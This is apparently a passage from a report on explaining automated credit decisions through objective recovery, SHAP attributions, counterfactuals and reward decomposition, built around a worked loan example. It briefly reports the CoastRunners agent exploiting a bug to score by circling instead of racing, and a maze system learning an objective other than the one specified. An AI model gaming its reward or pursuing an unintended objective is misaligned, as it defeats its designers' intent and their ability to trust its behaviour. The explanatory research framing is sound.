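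Misspecification can be worse than ambiguity because it may not be visible in the result. Suppose Ms K's lender automatically refuses anyone in their first year at a job, and the analyst doesn't know this. An applicant with no late payments who has just started work has a p of 0.12. The system would normally approve this applicant, but refuses because of the extra rule. The analyst infers that W is more than 600 / 0.12, or 5,000. Together with Mr L's approval, this gives a range of 5,000 to 6,000, which is narrower than before but does not contain the true figure.

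In this example the analyst wrongly thinks the system could have approved the loan. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that mistakes about which options an agent has can be catastrophic for the inference. They also cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Most of this research concerns people, whose biases are hard to model. Lending software may be simpler in that respect, but it often includes compliance rules, fraud checks and manual overrides that an outsider won't know about.

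### What changing the conditions can reveal

A change in conditions can make it possible to tell apart objectives that were previously indistinguishable. Suppose a competitor attracts most of the lender's starter customers, so that only 10 per cent return for the larger loan. Under the original rewards, a starter loan is now worth −50 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 300, or −23 euros, and the lender should stop offering them. Under the shaped rewards in the table, a starter loan still earns 85 euros, because that figure was calculated with the old return rate. An observer can therefore tell which of the two sets of rewards is right by seeing whether the lender stops.

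Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an analyst observes behaviour under the same reward function in two different environments, or with two different discount factors, the reward is usually fixed up to a constant. The environments have to differ in a way that separates immediate rewards from the value of future states. If they are too similar, small errors in measuring the policy can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

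*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to several experts who share a reward function but act in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, it also showed that a reward can sometimes predict behaviour correctly in a new environment even if the analyst has not fully identified it.

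This seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that observing an agent in more environments does not necessarily help. The results differ because Cao and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense and that the analyst knows the true transition probabilities, while Armstrong and Mindermann allow the agent to be wrong or irrational in unknown ways. If the lender's system overstates everyone's risk by 80 per cent, changing the earnings on a loan will not reveal the error, because W × p stays the same.

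Some researchers now aim to recover less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's strategy. It looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses as the true one, and finds that a single fixed pair of strategies may be too little evidence even for that. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions are reliable even when the reward is only partly known. For instance, an analyst may be able to correctly predict that the lender would refuse Mr L if earnings fell, without knowing whether its W is 4,500 or 2,500.

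### Why a system may not pursue its specified objective

The objective a system pursues can differ from the one its designers specified, and both can differ from what the designers wanted. There is therefore reason to recover the objective from behaviour even when the specified one is on file.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. Its designers wanted it to race, but the objective they specified was the score. An analyst who recovered the agent's objective perfectly would find the score and learn that the designers had chosen a poor measure of success.

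In the maze example in Hubinger and colleagues' work, by contrast, the system learns something other than the specified objective. This can happen when several objectives earn the same reward in training, which is another form of the identifiability problem. Suppose the lender specifies a W of 4,500 but trains its system only on applicants with a risk below 10 per cent or above 20 per cent. Any cut-off between those figures would score equally well in training. The system might settle on 17 per cent, which corresponds to a W of about 3,500. It would then approve people with a risk of 15 per cent, even though the specified objective requires refusing them.

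The lender's documents would give 4,500, and nothing in the training results would contradict them. The difference would appear only in decisions about applicants between 13.3 and 17 per cent. An analyst who recovered W from those decisions would describe the system more accurately than its designers did.

### Testing a recovered objective

Skalse and Abate point out that the accuracy a recovered reward needs depends on its use. A robot that copies an expert can use the wrong reward if it leads to the right behaviour, but someone who wants to understand the agent's motives needs the true one. Explaining a decision is closer to understanding motives, so testing whether the recovered objective predicts behaviour under familiar conditions isn't enough.

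It is still sensible to start by inferring the objective from some of the decisions and testing how well it predicts the rest. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They inferred weights for 22 road features from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a simpler model that assumes drivers always take the fastest route.

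The comparison with a simpler model matters because a high score alone might only mean that the behaviour was easy to predict. The taxi result is good evidence that drivers care about more than speed, but weaker evidence for any particular weight. As Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge, matching the features of the drivers' routes guarantees equal performance whatever the drivers' weights are. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly but only restates what the agent did.

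A harder test is to predict what the system will do when conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A robot trained with a method that mixes the reward with the training conditions failed completely. A robot using the reward recovered by a second method, which was designed to separate the two, learned to crawl. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have predictable results and rewards depend on the state alone. Lending meets neither condition, but the test does not depend on the method.

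A suitable test for Ms K's lender would be a fall in earnings per loan from 600 to 400 euros, perhaps because of a new cap on interest rates. The table compares three descriptions of the system that each fit all its past decisions.

| Description of the system | Held-out decisions | Mr L's result if earnings fall to 400 euros | Ms K's risk inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| W of 4,500 and accurate risk estimates | All correct | Refused | 0.20 |
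| W of 2,500 and risks overstated by 80 per cent | All correct | Refused | 0.36 |
| A fixed cut-off of 13.3 per cent, with no W | All correct | Approved | 0.20 |

The fall in earnings shows whether the cut-off is fixed, because a system that weighs earnings against defaults would lower its cut-off to 8.9 per cent and refuse Mr L. It doesn't distinguish between the two values of W. An analyst without access to the system would have to wait for such a change, and a cap on interest rates could change who applies for loans at the same time. The lender might also update its system in response, and the decisions before and after the change would then come from different objectives.

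### Opening the system

The last column of the table is available only to someone who can look inside the system. If the lender's logs show that the system put Ms K's risk at 0.20, that rules out a W of 2,500, because 2,500 × 0.20 is 500 and the system would have approved her. Approvals and refusals alone could not rule out that value, however many were recorded. A deployer that wants to be able to recover its system's objective later should therefore keep the risk estimates along with the results.

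Access also lets the company choose its own test cases. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an analyst who can choose an agent's environments. If the analyst can choose any environment and the agent acts optimally in each, a few environments are enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can resolve. When the choice is restricted, simply picking the most informative environment at each step does nearly as well as possible.

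Ms K's lender could start by testing invented applicants close to the cut-off. If the system accepts fractions of a year, it would refuse an applicant with one late payment and 3.6 years in the job, whose risk is 13.4 per cent, but approve the same applicant with 3.7 years, whose risk is 13.3 per cent. Those two results would put W between 4,478 and 4,511. The lender could also change the earnings figure to see whether the system uses it, or replace its estimate of Ms K's risk with another number to see whether the decision changes. An outside auditor who can submit test applications could do the first of these experiments but probably not the other two.

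For a system this simple, the lender could read 4,500 in the code. A large trained model may have no separate estimate of risk and no number that corresponds to W. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to recover the objectives of language models. The lender could still vary the inputs and measure how the decisions respond. Any W it reported would summarise those responses, and its accuracy would depend on how widely the lender had tested the system.

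## Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

The usual methods for explaining automated decisions require much less than recovering an objective does. Ms K's lender only has to run its system on inputs it chooses and record the results, which it can do even if a vendor built the system and keeps the code secret. From those results it can produce a feature attribution, which divides her estimated risk among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have got her the loan.

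### Dividing Ms K's risk among the inputs

SHAP is one of the most widely used attribution methods. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), building on a 1953 game theory result by Lloyd Shapley. Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the team. SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs in the same way.

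The calculation starts with the average prediction for a comparison group. It then sets the inputs to the applicant's own values, one after another, and records how far the average prediction moves each time. The movement can depend on the order, so an input's share is its average over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the share of input j:

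Φⱼ = Σ (|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!) × (v(J ∪ j) − v(J))

Here d is the number of inputs, J is any set of inputs that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of inputs in J. v(J) is the average prediction when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the comparison group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j (3! means 3 × 2 × 1), and Σ adds up the results for every J. With 30 inputs there are more than 500 million such sets for each input, so software often estimates the shares.

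Ms K has only two inputs. Suppose the lender compares her with a group of applicants who average half a late payment and five years in the job.

| Inputs set to Ms K's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9.5% |
| Late payments only | 17.0% |
| Years in job only | 12.5% |
| Both | 20.0% |

Her late payments add 7.5 points of risk whether SHAP counts them first (from 9.5 to 17) or second (from 12.5 to 20). Her short time in the job adds 3.0 points either way. SHAP therefore divides her extra 10.5 points into 7.5 for late payments and 3.0 for short employment.

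The order makes no difference here because the lender's formula adds the two effects together. Suppose the system also added four points for anyone with at least two late payments and less than three years in the job, and that nobody in the comparison group met either condition. Ms K's risk would be 24 per cent, and SHAP would split the extra four points equally, giving 9.5 points for late payments and 5.0 for the job. She could not tell from these figures that the combination had added to her risk. With five years in the job, her risk would have been seven points lower, although SHAP attributes only 5.0 points to the job.

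The explanation also depends on the comparison group. As in the US example, comparing Ms K with the average for all applicants would make her short time in the job the main factor instead of her late payments.

None of these shares depends on W, the lender's weight on a default. A lender with a W of 2,500 would calculate the same 7.5 and 3.0 points but would approve her. Converting the points into euros wouldn't help, because it would multiply both shares by W and leave their ratio the same. Ms K would learn why the system rates her as risky, but not how the lender weighs that risk against the income from a loan.

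The lender could instead attribute the decision itself to the inputs, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. With a single average applicant as the baseline, late payments would account for the whole refusal, because they alone take Ms K past the 13.3 per cent cut-off. If W were 3,200, the cut-off would be 18.75 per cent. Only late payments and her short time in the job together would exceed it, so each would get half. The shares depend on W, but Ms K could not work out W from them. However, the standard practice is to explain the score rather than the decision, as Günther and colleagues note.

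### Three changes that would have got her the loan

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies tell people how their circumstances would have to differ for the result to change. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued the same year that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, but the three proposed that companies provide counterfactuals anyway, for approvals as well as refusals, and whether or not the decision was fully automated.

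A counterfactual explanation identifies the values that led to a result, then gives other values that would have led to a different one with everything else the same. Ideally it changes as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues call finding the "closest possible world" in which the person gets the other result. It refers only to facts about the person, so the company doesn't have to reveal how the system works internally.

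With the true W of 4,500, three changes would have been enough for Ms K.

| Change | Late payments | Years in job | p | W × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | 450 |
| Nine years in the job | 2 | 9 | 0.13 | 585 |
| One late payment and four years in the job | 1 | 4 | 0.13 | 585 |

No smaller change would have reversed the decision. The system would still have refused her with one late payment and two years in the job, with two late payments and eight years, or with one late payment and three years.

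Which change is closest depends on how many years in a job count as equal to one late payment. If a late payment counts as one year, removing both late payments is closest, at a distance of two. If it counts as four years, the combined change is closest, at six. If it counts as ten, waiting until Ms K has nine years in the job is closest, at seven. A programmer has to choose this number, and each of these three choices would produce a different letter to her.

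*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations (2026)* distinguishes explanations that give sufficient reasons from those that give necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing tools for explaining individual results give sufficient reasons. Each change in the table would have been sufficient for Ms K to get the loan, but none was necessary, because either of the others would also have worked. An applicant who is told about only one change might easily think it was the only way she could have got a loan.

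### Who chooses what she hears

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing which facts to disclose gives the company a great deal of power, which it may use in its own interest. A lender that wants Ms K to come back might mention the combined change, which sounds achievable. A lender that wants to avoid an argument might mention only her time in the job, which she can't dispute.

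Even a well-meaning lender would find it hard to choose which counterfactual to give. Barocas and colleagues point out that changes in the data don't always match things people can do. An applicant who hears that she needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job, which would reset her length of employment. For Ms K, changing jobs would raise her estimated risk from 20 to 22 per cent. To advise her well, the lender would have to collect more information about her life, including whether she planned to change jobs.

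The choice also affects whether she can contest the refusal. Suppose both late payments belong to someone with a similar name, so Ms K's risk should have been 10 per cent and the lender should have approved her. She will spot the mistake immediately if the lender tells her that she needed a record without late payments, but she has no reason to suspect one if it says she needed nine years in the job. A SHAP explanation that listed her two late payments would also have revealed the error.

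Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates recourse, which means getting a better decision in future, from contesting, which means having grounds to demand that the company revoke a past decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the person believes. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong. Counterfactuals suit recourse better, and Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

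They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. Ms K could then ask what would have happened with no late payments, whatever the lender had chosen to tell her. The limit protects the lender, because every answer reveals more of the model. Barocas and colleagues had warned that giving people many explanations could eventually disclose all of it. Ms K's three counterfactuals already reveal a good deal. She needs nine years in the job with two late payments but only four with one, so a late payment adds about five years to the time she needs.

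Unlike the SHAP shares, these counterfactuals depend on W. If W were 3,200, either one fewer late payment or four years in the job would have been enough. But Ms K can't work back from the counterfactuals to W without the formula for p. An analyst couldn't use them to settle the ambiguities in recovering an objective either, because a system with a W of 2,500 that overstated every risk by 80 per cent would give the same three counterfactuals, and so would one with a fixed cut-off and no W.

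### Problems with complex models

Ms K's lender uses a one-line formula, but with more complex models, explanation methods often conflict. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the data scientists said they encountered such conflicts in their day-to-day work. If two methods rank the reasons for a refusal differently, a lender can choose the ranking it prefers without misreporting either.

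Explanations of similar cases can also differ sharply. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues calculated SHAP values for a model that predicts heart disease, comparing one patient with the 50 most similar patients. Among patients of nearly the same age, age raised the predicted risk for some and lowered it for others. In another case, the SHAP values for age rose steadily from younger to older patients, but increasing one patient's age would have lowered that patient's predicted risk. The contributions of the other inputs also changed with age, which a chart of age alone didn't show.

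A dishonest company could manipulate SHAP explanations without affecting any real decision. To calculate its averages, SHAP combines one person's values with other people's, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The company can change how its system treats these applicants, and this changes the share of a decision that SHAP attributes to each input. Günther and colleagues (2025) prove that this can make SHAP worthless even for a simple model with two inputs, if those inputs always have the same value in real data. They also cite research showing that outsiders find it hard to audit such explanations afterwards. Counterfactuals are vulnerable too, because a developer can deliberately train a model whose counterfactuals are unstable.

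The main result of the 2025 paper applies even when the company is honest and calculates everything exactly. It concerns whether an explanation tells the recipient anything about how the system would treat other cases. The recipient begins with a set of systems she considers possible. Learning the decision in her own case rules some of them out, and the explanation may rule out more. The decision alone leaves open certain patterns of results on a random sample of other cases, and Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one of those patterns.

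Whether an explanation passes this test depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. Decision trees, for example, sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a tree can contain any number of questions, it can treat every small group of applicants differently, and neither SHAP nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative. Both become informative if the recipient knows that the number of questions is limited. When a model just adds up a separate unlimited tree for each input, SHAP reports each input's contribution exactly but still fails the test.

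If Ms K knows that every late payment counts the same, she can work out from her 7.5 points that each one adds five, since she has one and a half more late payments than average. Otherwise, she can't rule out a system that ignores a single late payment or treats it as worse than two. Similarly, if she learns that nine years in the job would have been enough, she can't be sure that ten would be.

The one exception is a counterfactual that the company can guarantee is the closest. The applicant then also learns that the system would refuse everyone closer to her than the counterfactual, which is informative for any of the models in the paper. In Ms K's case, anyone can check the smaller changes by hand, but practical tools search for a nearby case with a different result and usually can't prove that there is no closer one. Giving more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative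 results hold for any finite number of them.

This standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. The proofs rely on models whose outputs can change abruptly between the cases Ms K knows about, and a real lender's model may be much smoother. Günther and colleagues accept that these explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, and they leave probabilistic conclusions to future work. The lender can check whether its model is smooth, but Ms K can't tell from the explanation.

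### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards as a remedy. The company gives its usual explanation and adds the range of cases in which it holds. Their example uses a decision tree trained on credit records from southern Germany. The applicant has no savings, and the card suggests saving 100 Deutschmarks and applying again. It adds that any amount above 100 marks will work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. The card also says that the system refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason.

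They prove that a counterfactual becomes informative once the company states such a region, either around the suggested change or around the applicant's current situation. A promise that further improvement in the same direction won't hurt is not enough. If the region is tiny, the card will at least show that the advice is fragile.

A card for Ms K might read: "We would have approved your application if you had been in your job for nine years or more, with no more than two late payments." She would then know that a tenth year in her job could not hurt her application and that a third late payment might.

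Under the AI Act, the vendor could also include cards with the information it must give the lender under Article 13, and the lender could use them to prepare its explanation under Article 86. However, Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and an applicant still has to trust the company's calculations.

The region on a card covers changes in the applicant's data but not in the lender's business. If the lender's earnings per loan fell from 600 to 400 euros, Ms K would need 14 years in the job instead of nine. She could not tell this from the card, but someone who knew the lender's objective could work it out.

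### What legal experts thought of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether explanations like these would meet the GDPR's requirements. They contacted about 30 specialists and received nine usable questionnaires, then held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether applicants were high-risk.

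All participants saw a chart of how much each input mattered across all applicants, which SHAP can also produce. Each then saw two of three methods for explaining an individual refusal: SHAP for that applicant, DiCE and LORE. DiCE lists slightly changed versions of the application that the system would approve. LORE gives the rule that led to the refusal and another that would lead to an approval.

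| Explanation | Participants | Enough information about the reasons? | Good enough to contest the decision? | Good enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP across all applicants | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP for one applicant | 8 | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | 6 | No agreement | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No | Half said no, half were unsure | Opinions varied |

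Each participant judged one refusal in which the system had correctly identified a high-risk customer and one in which it had made a mistake. Their answers differed little between the two. Most found the explanations hard to understand, and several wanted plain text instead of or alongside charts. Many wanted both a general description of the system and an explanation of the individual case.

Some also wanted a justification showing that the decision complied with the law. One said that most of the explanations did not support "the lines of argumentation that you would want to make as a person". Another thought DiCE would please customers by telling them how to improve their chances, but saw no way to use it to assess the risk of discrimination.

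The study had only four to nine participants per method, so it can't establish which method is best, and State and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results. Some of the criticism was about the charts rather than the methods. The more telling result is that the experts as a group found none of the methods clearly good enough for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. State and colleagues assumed in their scenario that the bank's explanations were true to its model, so deliberate manipulation was not the problem.

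The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the Court of Justice accepted that it could be sufficient to explain to CK how changes in her data would have affected the result. The Court was therefore more favourable to counterfactuals than many of these experts.

### How the methods fit the law

Feature attributions suit laws that ask which factors mattered most, and counterfactuals suit laws that ask what would have changed the result.

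| Legal wording | Best fit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Principal reason(s)" and "key factors" in US credit law | Attribution | A single correct ranking, since the order depends on the comparison group |
| "Relative importance" of the main parameters, for platform work | Attribution averaged over many workers | What the platform counts as good work |
| The effect of a change in the person's data, in the Court's GDPR example | Counterfactual | A rule for choosing which change to report |
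| "Procedure and principles actually applied", under the GDPR | Both, in part | How the lender turns a risk into a refusal |
| "Main elements of the decision", in Article 86 of the AI Act | Both, in part | The reasons of any human who made the final decision |
| What the system is "designed to optimise for", in Annex IV of the AI Act | Neither | The objective |

The two methods can complement each other. Barocas and colleagues observe that US principal reasons identify the facts that counted most heavily against a person, while counterfactuals describe near misses. Ms K's lender could report the shares of 7.5 and 3.0 points together with all three counterfactuals. She would then learn which data the system used, how much each fact mattered and what changes would have been enough to alter the decision.

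She still wouldn't know why the lender refuses people at 13.3 per cent rather than 24. Both methods take the cut-off as given, so they can't help her argue that the lender is too cautious. They also wouldn't show whether the lender treated her like other people. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told only that she has "insufficient credit history", and so can't check whether the assessment is accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper argues that people also need access to evidence, clear standards, somewhere to challenge the decision, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds. A statement of the lender's objective would not provide those either.

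### Decisions in a sequence

Both methods become harder to apply when a system makes a series of connected decisions. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) explains that most of these methods come from supervised learning, in which each prediction depends only on its inputs. In reinforcement learning, the causes of an action can lie in earlier events or in results the system expects later.

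The lender loses an average of 50 euros on each starter loan, but makes these loans because half the borrowers come back for a larger one. SHAP could divide an approval among the facts on the application form, but those facts don't include the profit on a loan the customer hasn't applied for yet. A counterfactual that explained the approval would be that the lender would have refused if only 10 per cent of borrowers came back, which is a change in the lender's market rather than in the customer's data.

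Counterfactuals also assume that one fact can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose a bank raises a customer's credit limit in March, she borrows more, and the bank cuts the limit in June because of her high balance. The bank could truthfully tell her that a lower balance would have prevented the cut. But her balance was partly a result of the bank's decision in March, and a different decision then might have changed her balance and everything that followed.

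Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the remaining gap with a simulated agent that must collect a key and open a lock of the same colour. Some squares on its route are icy, and crossing them carries a small risk of a large penalty. An attribution method could show which squares affected the agent's next move. But to understand why it takes the icy route, an observer also needs to know which key it has collected, where it is heading and that it puts speed ahead of safety.

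## Explanations that state what a system was trying to achieve

A goal-level explanation of Ms K's refusal might read: "We earn 600 euros on a loan and count a default as a loss of 4,500 euros. At your estimated risk of 20 per cent, the expected cost of a default was 900 euros, which is more than we would have earned." Researchers have developed several ways to produce such explanations, mainly for robots and game-playing agents, and have tested some on people.

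### Listing the terms and weights

The simplest method is to print the reward function, with the company listing each feature that earns the system a reward or a penalty and its weight. The lender's list would have two entries, +600 for a repaid loan and −3,900 for a default. A company with hundreds of features would have to shorten its list by leaving some out or by grouping related ones into broader categories, which researchers call abstractions.

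Sanneman and Shah compared many of these options in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Giving people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. But people understood a reward less well when it had more features, and complete or nearly complete lists took more mental effort. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than any other option except direct information, and they reduced mental effort when the reward was complex.

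*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) examines what makes an abstraction good. In one experiment, 51 people saw simplified maps of five-by-five grids in which each square had a reward between −1 and +1. Each map divided a grid into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column. Participants then ranked features of the grid by importance and drew the route they thought would earn the most reward.

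The more a map distorted the rewards, the worse people did. The correlation between distortion and correct rankings was −0.83 for one type of grid and −0.97 for the other, and for the routes it was −0.68 and −0.63. More detailed maps generally took more effort. A second experiment with 47 people, which used colours instead of squares, gave similar results for rankings and effort but not for routes. A short statement of an objective can therefore explain a system, provided its categories follow the real weights. If a bank listed "customer relationship" as an aim when most of that reward came from selling insurance, it would mislead its customers.

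Even an accurate list of weights doesn't make it obvious how the system will behave. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a study aimed at people who design rewards, participants tried to pick the reward functions that would lead to better behaviour. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93 per cent when they also saw a score for how well each function matched a person's preferences. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted the reward for a simulated landing craft. Agents trained on those rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the person had seen such a score and 20 per cent if not. Ms K is unlikely to do better with only a list of weights.

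### Reward decomposition

A list of weights is the same for every applicant. Reward decomposition applies the weights to one decision and shows how much each aim favoured the chosen action over the alternative. The designer first sorts the rewards into types with a plain meaning, such as earnings and defaults. The agent then learns a separate estimate for each type:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

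Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and each numbered Q counts only one type of reward. The agent chooses the action with the largest total. The explanation shows the separate estimates as a set of bars for each action, so a reader can compare them.

| Aim | Approve Ms K | Approve Mr L | Refuse either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money on loans | +600 | +600 | 0 |
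| Avoid defaults | −900 | −450 | 0 |
| Total | −300 | +150 | 0 |

The method can also explain the lender's starter loans, which lose 50 euros on average. The decomposition would show −50 for the starter loan and +135 for the larger loan that half the borrowers take a year later. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when each reward is expected to arrive.

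However, each bar combines a weight with an estimate of what will happen, so a system with a W of 2,500 and inflated risk estimates would also show −900 for Ms K. She would need to see the risk estimate as well to tell the two systems apart.

The company also needs to know the types of reward, which usually means building them into the agent's training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead gives a language model the code of the original reward function and has it split the code into components with short names. Someone still has to check that the names fit, and a lender whose vendor keeps the code secret can't use this method.

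*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of reward decomposition with 124 people who had no background in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it chose which of four areas to attack. They predicted each of its 14 decisions before seeing it. One group then saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps (images highlighting the parts of the input that mattered most), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions.

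Only the group that saw both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than people who had not. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random and lost points. It had stopped doing so by the time people watched it, but its estimates still included those penalties, even for attacks on enemies. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. The equivalent in a lender's system would be an overestimate of default risk left over from an earlier recession.

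The results for predictions were less encouraging. Accuracy varied between decisions and did not improve over time. For three of the decisions, the group given both explanations did worst and the control group did best. The group given both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Understanding a system's general aims did not reliably help people predict its individual decisions.

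Septon, Huber and colleagues later asked people to judge which rewards agents prioritised in a driving simulation and a version of Pacman (*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Reward decomposition improved these judgements in both settings. Adding a video summary of the agent's behaviour to the decomposition did not improve them further overall.

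### Describing intended outcomes

An explanation can also describe the future the agent was counting on. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. Their method keeps a second record while the agent learns. Each time the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it also updates a "belief map" of how often it expects to reach each later state and take each later action, with more distant events counting for less. Multiplying these expected frequencies by the rewards gives back the agent's estimate:

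Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a, s′, a′) × r(s′, a′)

H is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action a′ in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For a starter loan, H would contain one starter loan now and 0.45 larger loans later, because the borrower has a 50 per cent chance of returning and the discount is 0.9. With values of −50 euros for the starter loan and 300 euros for a larger one, the total is 1 × (−50) + 0.45 × 300, or 85 euros.

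In one experiment, a poorly trained blackjack agent stopped taking cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21. Simulating the game would not have revealed this mistake, since a simulation shows what would happen rather than what the agent had learned to expect.

Yau and colleagues also proved that nobody can, in general, recover such an explanation from the agent's value estimates after training. In their example, an agent has two routes that are both worth 2 points, and the number 2 doesn't reveal which route the agent expects to follow. Similarly, a value of 85 euros for a starter loan could mean a loss now and a profit next year, or an immediate profit of 85 euros. A company that wants to give such explanations therefore has to plan for them before training. The map matches the values exactly only for agents that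 store a separate value for every state and action, and neural networks only approximate this match.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can work out an agent's goal from an explanation that doesn't name it. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants saw four types of explanation, answered four multiple-choice questions about each, and rated how well they had understood it.

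| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from training of what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Guessing would have given the right answer 25 per cent of the time. The two forward-looking explanations did best, but the reward forecasts mainly helped people recognise the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only its rewards were negative. For every goal, the highlighted image, a form of feature attribution, led people to a wrong answer more often than to the right one.

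People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They rated the description of the next move almost as highly as the video, although their answers based on it were little better than guesses. Even when they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. A lender therefore couldn't show that its explanations work by asking applicants whether they found them clear. None of the four explanations plainly stated the goal, so the study doesn't show that people would misunderstand one that did.

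### Explaining an objective that nobody wrote down

A reward function that a company has learned from behaviour may be a neural network with no terms to list. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain such a function by comparing two courses of action. The comparison shows how the reward would change if the system acted differently, whereas an ordinary counterfactual changes facts about the applicant. In their illustration, a car receives a reward of 4 for driving straight ahead and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, so a reader could reasonably guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

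The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a record of the system's behaviour and choose a point where it could have acted differently.
2. Search for an alternative sequence of actions from that point. A good alternative is short, realistic and similar to the original but earns a clearly different reward. It should also start from an important decision and add something to the examples already shown.
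3. Show both sequences with the average reward that the learned function gives each one.

For the lender, the original sequence could be a starter loan followed by a larger loan to the same customer, with an average reward of 125 euros per step. The alternative could be the same starter loan followed by a refusal, with an average of −25 euros. The comparison would show that the lender's profit comes from the larger loan.

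Wehner and colleagues tested this on a neural network instead of human readers. They learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations of an agent rescuing people from a simulated fire, then trained the network on 800 pairs of sequences. Its predictions for new sequences had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so it had learned only part of the reward function. It learned most from pairs with a large difference in reward. Short sequences did not clearly help the network more, but they might help people more, since people can follow only a few features at once.

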